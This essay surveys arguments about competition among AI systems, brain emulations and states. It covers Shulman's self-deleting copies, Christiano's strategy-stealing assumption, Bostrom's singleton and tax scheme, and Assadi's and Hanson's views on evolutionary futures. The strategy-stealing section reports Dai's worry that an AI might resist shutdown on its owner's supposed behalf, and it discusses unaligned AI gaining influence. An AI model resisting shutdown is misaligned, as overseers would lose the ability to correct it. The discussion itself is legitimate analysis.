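Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and each doubles its revenue with every new model. One releases a model every 26 weeks. The other waits 14 days before using each model to develop the next, so it needs 28 weeks. If nothing else changes, the faster company takes about 46 years to reach 99% of their combined revenue. If the wait is 90 days, this takes about ten years. In practice the slower company could do other work while it waited, so both figures probably exaggerate the disadvantage.

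A company could therefore keep up a 14-day wait for a long time, but it would not achieve much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of Claude once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei hopes slowing down will give alignment research "an extra year or two." The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen the wait over time.

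A rival could exploit the longer wait, which is a good reason to require it by law. Bostrom likewise expects restraint to fail if only some competitors practice it, because the others outgrow them. However, a national law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the other side sprints to catch up. The side that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. On this view, Amodei should put less effort into chip controls and more into giving China evidence of accidents.

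Each side would also need to know whether the other was waiting. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground ones, which they could not. A data center where an AI system is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

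## Strategies for keeping one's values while competing

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down can still try to match them without giving up its values. Shulman's (2012) Eudaimonians, for example, race the Locusts to distant galaxies and put off building happy societies until they arrive. Shulman had earlier argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that selection among brain emulations would favor groups that keep their values almost unchanged.

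### Copies that accept deletion

Members of such a group, a superorganism, let others delete them whenever that helps the group. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would allow this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone carries on your memories and character. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. The survey question didn't cover a copy who shares only her past, which is usually the only kind a deleted em would leave behind.

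An em might also accept deletion even if she regards it as death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects. Even an em who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about each other, because if they matter equally to her, she gets more of what she wants when they help one another.

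Ems who accept deletion, like the "spurs" in Hanson's book, are cheaper workers. If each short task goes to a new copy of an em saved when she was rested and alert, no copy has to work tired. If an ordinary em sleeps a third of the day and otherwise works at 70% of her best speed, a series of rested copies would do a little over twice as much work on the same computer. Shulman also expects large gains from training. A group could teach a million copies of one em in different ways, make the best performer the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Once wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers.

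The same methods keep values stable. The group tests one em's loyalties exhaustively, saves her state, and replaces each working copy with a fresh one before experience can change it.

Hanson doubted much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog. He observed that species and human organizations often enforce loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but are much less successful in a nation. Resetting copies could also lose useful skills. If one copy becomes a better surgeon and another a better lawyer, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into the em who supplies the next batch. The em who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks property and contracts would provide most of the gains anyway. For example, an em could agree before it exists that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer.

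A reader of the post added that a million copies that each put itself first would have identical values but would not form a superorganism. Hanson's contracts seem sufficient for most ordinary work, but they need a court to enforce them, and Shulman's argument is strongest where there is no court.

### Inspectors who forget, and armies that don't mind dying

Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different em, might want to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to admit each other's inspectors for fear of spying. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, running inside a program whose code anyone can read. Each member can raise the alarm independently. The teams may send only short public messages, so that nobody can hide secret information in them, and they regularly return to their saved state, which erases any secrets they have seen.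 These teams could check what a data center is doing, which nobody can tell from outside.

A government could use the same technique against its own citizens. With enough computers, it could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, and none of the copies would ever change sides. Shulman notes that this could protect a liberal democratic constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to fight. In his example, a country can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That should deter people who each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could restore its lost members from saved files as it built new computers, so it might regard the losses as routine. The example assumes that the files and enough industry to build the computers survive.

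Shulman concludes that superorganisms would probably predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition, and that they would make a singleton easier to form. He extended the argument from ems to intelligent programs generally in a 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Superorganisms avoid changing their values, but any resources they spend on those values are unavailable for competing. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied a simpler version of this problem by modeling traders who follow different rules for how much to save and which assets to buy. They explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that a trader eventually owns everything if his rule makes his share of total wealth grow faster on average than anyone else's. One such rule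 is to save at least as large a fraction as any other trader and to divide the savings among possible outcomes according to their true probabilities.

The second part of that rule favors caution. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet on either side returns double the stake. A trader who bets all his savings on heads each time expects to gain 20% per toss, but he loses everything at the first tails, and his chance of lasting ten tosses is 0.6%. A trader who puts 60% of his savings on heads and 40% on tails each time expects to gain only 4% per toss, but over many tosses his wealth grows by about 2% per toss.

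An altruist who wants as many good lives as possible, and thinks that twice the money would create twice as many, has a reason to put everything on heads every time. But she would have to bet like a more cautious person to survive in the competition. Blume and Easley report that in another kind of model, where total wealth is limited and traders can insure against every outcome, survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes toward risk.

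Without full insurance, accurate beliefs can be a handicap. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, traders who see that it is a poor investment may sensibly save less and spend more. As a result, they can lose all their wealth to the optimists.

### The difference between 98% and 99%

Suppose two funds start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One reinvests 99% of its wealth each cycle, and the other reinvests 98% because it spends an extra 1% on something it values, such as free concerts. After n cycles, the first fund is (0.99/0.98)^n times as rich as the second.

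| Cycles | First fund's wealth compared with the second's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | about 25,650 times |

If the second fund postpones its concerts and also reinvests 99%, the two funds stay equal, and the second can hold far more concerts later. If investments return 10% per cycle, 1% of its wealth after 1,000 cycles would pay for more than 1,800 times as many concerts as it could have held over all 1,000 cycles without postponing.

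The handicap returns when the concerts begin. If the first fund continues to reinvest 99%, the second will have half as much wealth as the first after about 68 more cycles. Postponement therefore works best when the competition eventually ends, as it does for the Eudaimonians once nobody can reach any more galaxies.

Evolution may favor patience in a similar way. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modeled a population that has grown as large as its environment allows. In such a population, selection favors people who act as if the well-being of each future generation counted as much as their own. In a growing population, selection favors some discounting of the future, because a child born earlier can have descendants sooner. According to *Natural selection and saving*, an economist's blog post, Hansson and Stuart estimated from European population growth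 since 1500 that people should discount the future by zero to a few percent a year.

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, arrived at a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year, or ln 2 per generation. The 2 fits a child's inheriting only half of each parent's genes. An exact copy inherits all of them, so the corresponding rate would be ln 1, or zero. *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, applies both the biological and the financial research to our descendants and notes that asexual reproduction favors investors who are as patient as possible.

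Patience is compatible with a wide range of goals. Someone who wants beautiful cities in a million years can save as much as someone who wants paper clips then. Selection for patience works against people who want things now.

### Stealing the best strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about certain two-player board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

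Christiano imagines that AI systems with goals nobody wanted control 1% of the world's resources, while people control 99%. Whatever plan the AI systems use to gain influence, a group of people with another 1% could use a similar plan. If 99 groups do this, people should keep about 99% of the influence. People don't need to know yet what they want, since they can use this influence for almost anything later.

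He treats this as an assumption to examine, and lists ways it could fail.

| Possible advantage for the unwanted AI | Why people might not be able to copy it |
|---|---|
| Goals that are easy to check | Training an AI or running a company to raise sales is easier than making customers' lives better |
| Simple goals | Allies find it easier to unite around them |
| No need to keep people alive | People may have to survive to decide how to use their resources |
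| Persuasion | Some values may be easier to argue for than others |
| Threats | One side may care less about what a war would destroy |
| Recklessness | People may refuse risks that a rival accepts |
| Stable goals | People's values may change for the worse over time |
| No interest in the present | People also want to spend some of their resources now |

In the discussion that followed, Dai also warned that an AI that obeys its owner may carry out the owner's mistakes, such as handing resources to an AI with different goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader instructions, such as to make money and keep it under the owner's control, which the AI should interpret as the owner would after reflection. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being shut down if it believed that the owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running.

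Dai's objection shows that copying a ruthless rival's strategy takes some control away from the owner. An AI will miss opportunities if it waits for permission, but if it acts without asking, it has to be right about what its owner wants.

### Will values stop depending on competition?

Christiano's groups would keep their goals while almost everything else about them changed. Writers on internet forums call this decoupling, meaning that competition would no longer determine which values are common. One participant in the debate estimated a more than 30% chance that decoupling never happens. He argued that agents who insist on particular values must check that their successors share them, while agents who accept almost any successor can skip the checks. For example, countries often lost control of the colonies they founded, but some of those colonies became very influential.

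Carelessness about checking successors can spread even when it doesn't benefit the values of anyone who practices it. Suppose a cautious lineage checks every successor and grows by 10% per cycle. A careless lineage grows by 11%, but 2% of its members change their values each cycle. The members who still hold the founder's values increase by only about 8.8% per cycle, so the founder would have done better to check. But if the members who changed are careless too, the careless lineage as a whole still grows by 11%. It goes from 1% to 99% of the population in 1,016 cycles, by which time only about one member in 800 million holds the founder's values.

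This result depends on how much effort the checks take. Comparing an exact copy with its original takes very little, but nobody can check a newly designed mind that way. The same participant guessed that carelessness would bring the most advantage where resources or designs were new and unclaimed, and that values would be more stable elsewhere. He also pointed out that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that enforce conformity most strictly. That is weak evidence about AI, because no society has been able to copy its citizens or restore them to an earlier state.

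If he is right, any plan to compete now and serve human values later will probably fail, because the values will change during the competition. A fanatical AI that wanted to fill the universe with paper clips would have the same problem. He guessed that a future run by whatever minds evolved would be about 10% as good as one in which people stayed in control. He suggested building AI systems that people would be glad to see flourish on their own terms. He thinks the choice of first systems could have lasting effects even under fierce competition, much as animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago.

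### Values that can't wait

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could compete even if AI systems reliably pursued the goals people gave them. If a parent hires a guard to protect her children, an intruder has to beat the guard, however weak the parent and children are. Similarly, AI systems could compete on behalf of people who had become useless as workers.

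Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races that leave everyone worse off, since everyone has a reason to agree to stop. A group that wants paper clips would rather keep a galaxy for paper clips than burn it to go 1% faster. Locusts would gladly burn it, so they have no reason to agree. An audience member objected that real competitors would be only partly like Locusts. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push them to become more like Locusts, because any agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

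He also mentioned values that are themselves a competitive disadvantage, such as rules against lying and stealing, a refusal to use methods that cause suffering, and a duty to protect fragile human beings. A group can't postpone acting on these values the way it can postpone concerts, because starving people need food now and today's promises can't be kept in a million years.

Some of these costs would stay small. Suppose feeding people costs a group 1% of its wealth in the first cycle and the same fixed amount in every later one, while investments return 10% per cycle. The cost shrinks as a share of the budget, and the group ends up only about 11% poorer than its rival, however long they compete. A rule against cheating is more like reinvesting 98%, if every new deal offers another chance to cheat. Then the gap keeps growing unless cheats get caught or lose their trading partners.

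When someone asked whether bad values might have handicaps too, Carlsmith agreed that his argument was a little unfair, because he could pick the most dangerous rival from all imaginable value systems, and real competition might never produce that rival. He also questioned whether a world of Locusts would be worthless. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight each other, and nobody knows whether minds like that could lack consciousness.

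### Threats and war

A peaceful group could copy a superorganism's willingness to lose its own members. But in Shulman's example, the attacker also has to kill everyone on the other side. A group that cares about strangers can't do that without giving up the values it is trying to protect, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from it.

A threat might not require many resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a group with a tiny share of the universe could trigger it deliberately, that group could threaten all the others.

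Ordinary war would matter less if defenders had a large advantage, because each group could then keep what it already held. The same commenter thought this was about 80% likely in space, and estimated that unrestricted competition with Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about this. He thinks the best futures would require strong limits on at least the most Locust-like competitors, even though whoever enforced those limits could also be dangerous.

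### The same strategies in other hands

Strategies that work for nearly any patient agent tend to preserve whatever division of power existed when everyone began using them. A dictator can reset his police as easily as a democracy can, and a sadist can reinvest 99% of his wealth while he waits. This is good if people with decent values hold 99% of the resources at that point, as in Christiano's example, but bad if they hold 1%.

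These strategies may also begin too late. Assadi points out that competition can change what people or digital minds value before anyone has the power to stop it. Those who eventually choose the future would then do so according to the altered values. Shulman therefore recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first ems for benevolence while people can still influence them.

Even careful founders would have some mistaken beliefs, and a method that prevented all change would preserve those along with their values. If kind and sincere slaveholders had used such a method to found a superorganism in 1750, their successors would still own slaves. If the founders had let their successors reconsider, some might have freed the slaves, but others might have stopped being kind.

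## Bostrom's proposal to change what is fit, and the case against central control

Superorganisms, patient investors and strategy-stealers all try to succeed under the existing terms of competition. In 2004 Bostrom proposed changing those terms so that agents who remain conscious and enjoy their lives would be the ones who multiply. He argued that only an authority without rivals could do this for long, but many people would fear such an authority more than they fear the competition.

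Bostrom argues that if evolution leads by default to his scenarios of mindless or joyless work, individuals can't prevent it by choosing better lives, because those who choose growth will outgrow them. He says people acting together could either keep ruthless variants from arising or change the fitness function so that ruthlessness is no longer an advantage.

### Why prevention is not enough

Accidental mutations would be easy to stop. Engineers could encrypt a machine's building instructions so that almost any random change would ruin the copy, and biological parents could screen their embryos or clone themselves. But uploads also change through learning and redesign, and one might come to care only about copying itself. Nobody could reliably predict this from the upload's code. To rule it out, a government would have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and social reform, and Bostrom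 thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

The ban would also come too late. Some people alive today would gladly upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if that helped them spread. Since a variant's starting share matters little, even a handful of them would eventually dominate, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. He would use prevention only against specific dangers that are easy to avoid, such as with a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

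### A tax on ruthlessness

Changing the fitness function is less drastic than it sounds, because every society already influences which kinds of people do well. A talented burglar, for example, prospers in a town without police and does badly in a town with them. Bostrom rejects the complaint that he wants to help the weak and unfit, because the rules partly determine who is fit.

Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate all other agents. Eudaemonic agents need only some niche in which they are the fittest, and many other agents would be harmless or useful to them, as other species are to people. Even robots that own property but have no feelings might help. If eudaemonic agents owned the whole economy, and such robots made it ten times as large but kept four fifths of it, the eudaemonic agents would still have twice as much as before.

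A ban on outsourcing mental work could protect the niche, but it would waste a lot, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, an upload saved 30 cents by renting a module to do its accounts. A tax of 40 cents per rental would lead it to do its own accounts, but it would still rent a module for a job on which renting saved $5.

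Suppose eudaemonic agents earn 4% per cycle and other agents earn 6%, and the two groups start with equal wealth. Without a tax, the others are nearly 7 times as rich after 100 cycles and about 13,700 times as rich after 500. A tax of one sixth on the others' earnings reduces their return to 5%. If the revenue goes to the eudaemonic agents, their return rises to 5% too, and the two groups stay equally wealthy for as long as the tax lasts.

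This balance also restores itself. If some misfortune left the eudaemonic agents with only a tenth of all wealth, the revenue would go to a much smaller group, whose return would jump to 13% until it had caught up. For a tax rate t and a eudaemonic share e of all wealth, the two returns are equal when

6 × (1 − t) = 4 + 6 × t × (1 − e) / e, which gives e = 3t.

With a tax of one sixth, the mix of agents therefore tends toward an even split, and with a tax of one thirtieth it tends toward a eudaemonic share of 10%. In this simple economy, the government chooses the long-run mix when it sets the tax rate.

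But the tax office has to know which agents are eudaemonic. An agent that earned 6% and passed as eudaemonic would avoid the tax and collect the subsidy, for a return of 7%, and such impostors would multiply faster than any other agents. The auditors in Bostrom's essay inspect minds directly, so they might catch an agent that only pretends to love music, but nobody has the test for consciousness they would need to catch one that only pretends to be conscious.

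### Why a free market might not do the same job

People who value joyful lives can spend their own money on them, but Bostrom gives three reasons why a government should still interfere: insecure property, drifting values and a public good that nobody pays for.

If the other agents become very powerful, they might rob the eudaemonic ones, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Each side could rob the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Secure property rights also wouldn't protect resources that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars.

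Even agents whose property is safe may stop caring about what they once valued, or their successors may not care about it. Each such loss must be offset by a convert from the other side. In the tax example, suppose that 1% of eudaemonic wealth passes to agents who want only growth in every cycle. As the eudaemonic share falls from 50%, the subsidy per remaining agent rises, and the share settles at about 29%. In a free market, the share would keep falling.

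Bostrom also suggests "safety pacts" against unwanted changes. Before an upload installs a new ability, it makes a copy of itself and gives that copy the power to undo the change within a set period. This would catch a sudden change of character, but it might miss a slow one if each new copy is made from an upload that has already changed a little.

The third problem would remain even if property were safe and values never changed. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic life continues, and a conservation fund could ensure it for $10 million. If everyone gave $10, everyone would be better off. But one person's $10 is only a millionth of what the fund needs, and that contribution is worth about a hundredth of a cent to the giver, so most people keep their money and the fund fails.

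### The untaxed neighbor

A country that adopts the tax grows at 5% per cycle. A rival power that taxes nobody and cares only about growth can grow at 6%. The rival's wealth relative to the first country's increases 2.6-fold over 100 cycles and about 114-fold over 500. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear at the level of countries instead of individuals. The taxing country would become marginal or disappear unless it repealed the tax.

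The government might repeal the tax long before that. If it foresaw its decline, it would have a reason to cut the subsidy at once, just as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before any careless rival had overtaken the company. Among uploads, the decline might also be quick, because a cycle could last only days.

Bostrom proposes a singleton, which would have no outside competitors and so would not have to grow as fast as it could. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of great powers, or even a moral code so widely shared that people everywhere enforce it. He thinks it could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, as long as it kept the ability to step in if one went wrong.

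How badly a country needs a singleton depends on how much it wants to protect.

| Tax on the others' return | Eudaemonic share it maintains | Growth per cycle | Untaxed rival's relative gain after 100 cycles | After 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 10% | 5.8% | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1/6 | 50% | 5.0% | 2.6 times | 114 times |
| 3/10 | 90% | 4.2% | 5.5 times | about 5,200 times |

A country that kept a tenth of its wealth with eudaemonic agents and started out three times as rich as its rival would still be ahead after 500 cycles. If the competition ended by then, the country would never have needed a singleton. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore strongest for a society that wants most of its resources to go to good lives, and for a competition with no foreseeable end.

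Space makes enforcement harder, since a colony may be thousands of light-years from the capital. Bostrom proposes giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law to pass that desire on. The singleton could also postpone colonization until its engineers knew how to instill it reliably, but the plan works only if no group leaves early.

### Permanent alliances

In Bostrom's other route, some eudaemonic agents survive the war by permanently joining the winning coalition. He expects rival coalitions to bid for the support of agents who haven't yet chosen a side.

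Bostrom doesn't recommend this route. The war would use up resources through weapons and destruction, many eudaemonic agents would back losing sides, and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone. The winning alliance would also have to keep new kinds of agents from overthrowing its constitution, probably through special taxes and a ban on the most dangerous types. It would then be a singleton, and he thinks people could form one with fewer losses by agreeing to it in advance.

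The bidding could also go badly for eudaemonic agents. Coalitions bid for allies who help them win, and eudaemonic agents are by assumption less productive. They might get good terms when the sides are evenly matched and every ally counts, but have little to offer a coalition that is already winning.

### Three things that could stop evolutionary change

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad. He argues that it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination among independent states, or a strong advantage for defenders. His list is longer than Bostrom's because states could coordinate without forming a single authority, and well-defended communities wouldn't need to coordinate at all.

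History gives mixed evidence about whether a world government will form. Human societies have grown from small bands into a global economy with a few superpowers, which might suggest that world government comes next, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. States might gradually hand over power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest after a spurt of growth. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar spurt could take a country from 15%, roughly the share that China and the United States each have, to 95%.

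Wealth alone might not be enough to conquer another country. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul make an attack on it very unattractive. Conquest is also a problem for Bostrom's proposal, because in the tax example the country most likely to outgrow the rest is the one that never taxed anybody. If that country founded the singleton, it would have no reason to adopt the policies he wants a singleton for.

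Coordination among equals can work on a small scale. The economist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s. They drew lots for starting spots and moved one spot each day. Anyone who cheated took fish from the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could police the system themselves.

States find this harder because they can't easily commit themselves. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed territory, but then it would be stronger and might demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another idea is for rivals to jointly build robots that enforce a treaty automatically.

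Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the robots' software. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote code that looked like a sound test for nuclear warheads but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material. A large neural network may also be no easier to read than a brain. Assadi therefore doubts the common view that advanced AI systems will cooperate almost perfectly because they can read each other's code.

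A community with a strong enough defense could ignore its rivals. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land, but for thousands of years they couldn't reach the remote Andaman Islands, where some people still live by hunting and gathering. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Nobody knows whether, until then, space favors defenders, who might see an attack coming from far away, or attackers, who can launch very fast projectiles from any direction. Defense also protects only what a community already holds, so if the first to arrive keeps each empty star, the most eager colonizers still get most of the stars.

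### How likely it is that none of them will exist

If all three conditions fail, an evolutionary future follows, on Assadi's view. This gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defense)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed, and the whole calculation assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. Someone who gives each condition an even chance gets 12.5%. To get below 1%, that person would have to think each condition was nearly 80% likely, even after the others had failed.

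The paper doesn't endorse any number. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi puts the product for the three conditions at about one tenth, without giving a separate figure for each. The host had expected a higher figure. Assadi replied that someone who regards an evolutionary future as the default probably thinks it could happen even under a world government, because the government would fail to prevent it. He has some sympathy for that view, so he treats his figure as a minimum.

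A world government could fail from within, because its officials would compete for promotion and its regions for money, and the winners might be those who best serve themselves. The host of Hear This Idea raised Ostrom's related problem of who enforces the rules on the enforcers. Bostrom's singleton needs both a tax code and a solution to this problem.

### Tyranny, error and stagnation

Bostrom treats the question of what to do now as separate from his argument, and he himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Past tyrannies had neighbors, and Assadi said on Hear This Idea that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its leaders could see that life was going better elsewhere. A world government would leave no foreign example to copy, no safe country for exiles and no foreign army to fear.

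Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could let its economy and science decline without falling behind anyone. It might even prefer stagnation, since officials can prevent all change more easily than they can work out which changes threaten the regime. Lie detection, surveillance and AI systems with fixed goals would help a benevolent singleton keep its promises, but they would help a tyrant just as much.

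A well-meaning singleton could do lasting damage by mistake. The tax requires an official definition of a eudaemonic life. If that definition left out something important that nobody had noticed yet, the tax would steadily remove it from the population, and no other country would be trying a different definition. An essay from the research organization Forethought proposes, as a partial remedy, that AI systems making important decisions should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. It argues that this would be much better than locking in present values. But another Forethought discussion raises the worry that people will reject any moral conclusion that seems weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre anyway.

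Whether a singleton is worth these risks depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that competition destroys half the value of the future, and that a world government would certainly prevent this. The government then saves 5% of the future's value in expectation. If a permanent tyranny would leave the future with no value, the government does more expected harm than good once the chance of tyranny exceeds 5%. If competition had a 50% chance of doing the same damage, people could accept a risk of tyranny of up to 25%.

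Assadi guesses that an evolutionary future would be better than nothing, which is a reason not to take extreme risks to avoid it. He also suspects that efforts to avoid it might achieve little, because deliberate decisions have little influence on history if competition mostly determines it. He is more optimistic about promoting agreements between states, since these also make war less likely.

### Hanson's fear of too little competition

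Hanson thinks the world already has too little selection. In a 2024 talk outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he claimed that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last few centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war now destroy far fewer of them. Cultures keep changing, but little removes the harmful changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift.

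People can't easily correct drift by thinking about it, because they often don't know what their customs are for. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives the example of a people in Canada who used divination with bones to decide where to hunt caribou. This made the hunters' choices random, so the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid. If a reformer had abolished the practice as superstition, the hunters might have caught less.

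Drift may also be faster in modern cultures because they teach more abstract values. A child can copy a way of setting a trap fairly exactly, but two children told to respect others may draw quite different conclusions. Hanson argues in *Abstraction Worsens Drift* that people infer such values from examples, which adds noise each time they pass the values on. The errors may cancel out when many people copy many different examples, but they don't when everyone learns from the same few films, songs and historical events.

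Merging cultures could be dangerous because no other culture would be left to replace the merged one if it failed. If 1,000 separate cultures each have a 20% chance per century of adopting a ruinous habit, about 800 survive the first century and can resettle the land of the others. Even without resettlement, about 107 are left after ten centuries. A single world culture with the same 20% risk has only an 11% chance of lasting that long. A singleton that imposed one way of life would expose humanity to the same risk.

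*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as saying that his culture's songs and stories bring tears to his eyes, but that he now sees that culture as broken. He has no easy solution. In *Our Big Oops*, he imagines new groups growing until they take over the world, as Christians took over the Roman Empire. They would then become rich and peaceful, and start to drift culturally themselves.

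### Replies to Hanson

Cultures can sometimes notice their own mistakes, although the calculation assumes they can't. When scientists found that certain industrial gases were damaging the ozone layer, governments agreed to restrict them without any country having to collapse first. Foresight can replace selection in this way, but it works best on problems that people can measure, so it may not help with a custom whose purpose nobody understands. Some of what Hanson calls drift may also be a sensible response to new conditions, since a rule that prevented famine is less useful where food is plentiful.

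In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi questions whether cultures are converging. Hanson's main evidence includes the similarity of regulations across many countries, such as those on nuclear power. Assadi points out that several countries also banned alcohol in the early 20th century. Medieval scholars shared Latin and a few great universities, and before the First World War several European monarchs were grandchildren of Queen Victoria. He suspects that unity among elites rises and falls, though it may spread further today when it rises because the whole world is connected.

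Hanson applies the same reasoning to whoever comes after humanity. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, the podcast host Faggella presents Hanson's warning that people are losing the capacities that once made civilizations robust, and that without a radical change of course, the present order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. *Our Big Oops* argues that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to survive.

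Intelligence alone wouldn't ensure an AI system's survival. *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, an online essay against replacing humanity, describes hypothetical ants as clever as pigeons but without the instincts to dig nests, leave trails to food or care for their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, ants would soon die out. Similarly, an AI system that writes better laws than any parliament might be unable to keep its own power stations running for a century.

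This is a good reason to require that a successor be adaptive, but many terrible successors would also meet the requirement, including Bostrom's colonies of unconscious modules, which are extremely adaptive. A lineage that gives up everything it cared about in order to survive hasn't achieved its aims through its descendants, even if it has many.

Which traits are adaptive also depends on the fitness function. Under Bostrom's tax, agents who dance and make friends keep their share of the wealth, so they are as adaptive as anyone in that environment. Hanson would therefore have to show that the environment can't last. Assadi mentions Hanson's argument that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to rot with age, and that a world government without competitors might do the same.

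Competition within a singleton could slow this down. Companies could still compete for customers and politicians for votes, and separate cultures could try different ways of living and copy whichever worked. Common rules would forbid the most ruthless methods. Parts could fail and be replaced without the whole system failing. But nothing outside the singleton would test the common rules, so the people living under them would have to recognize when the rules had gone bad and still be free to change them.
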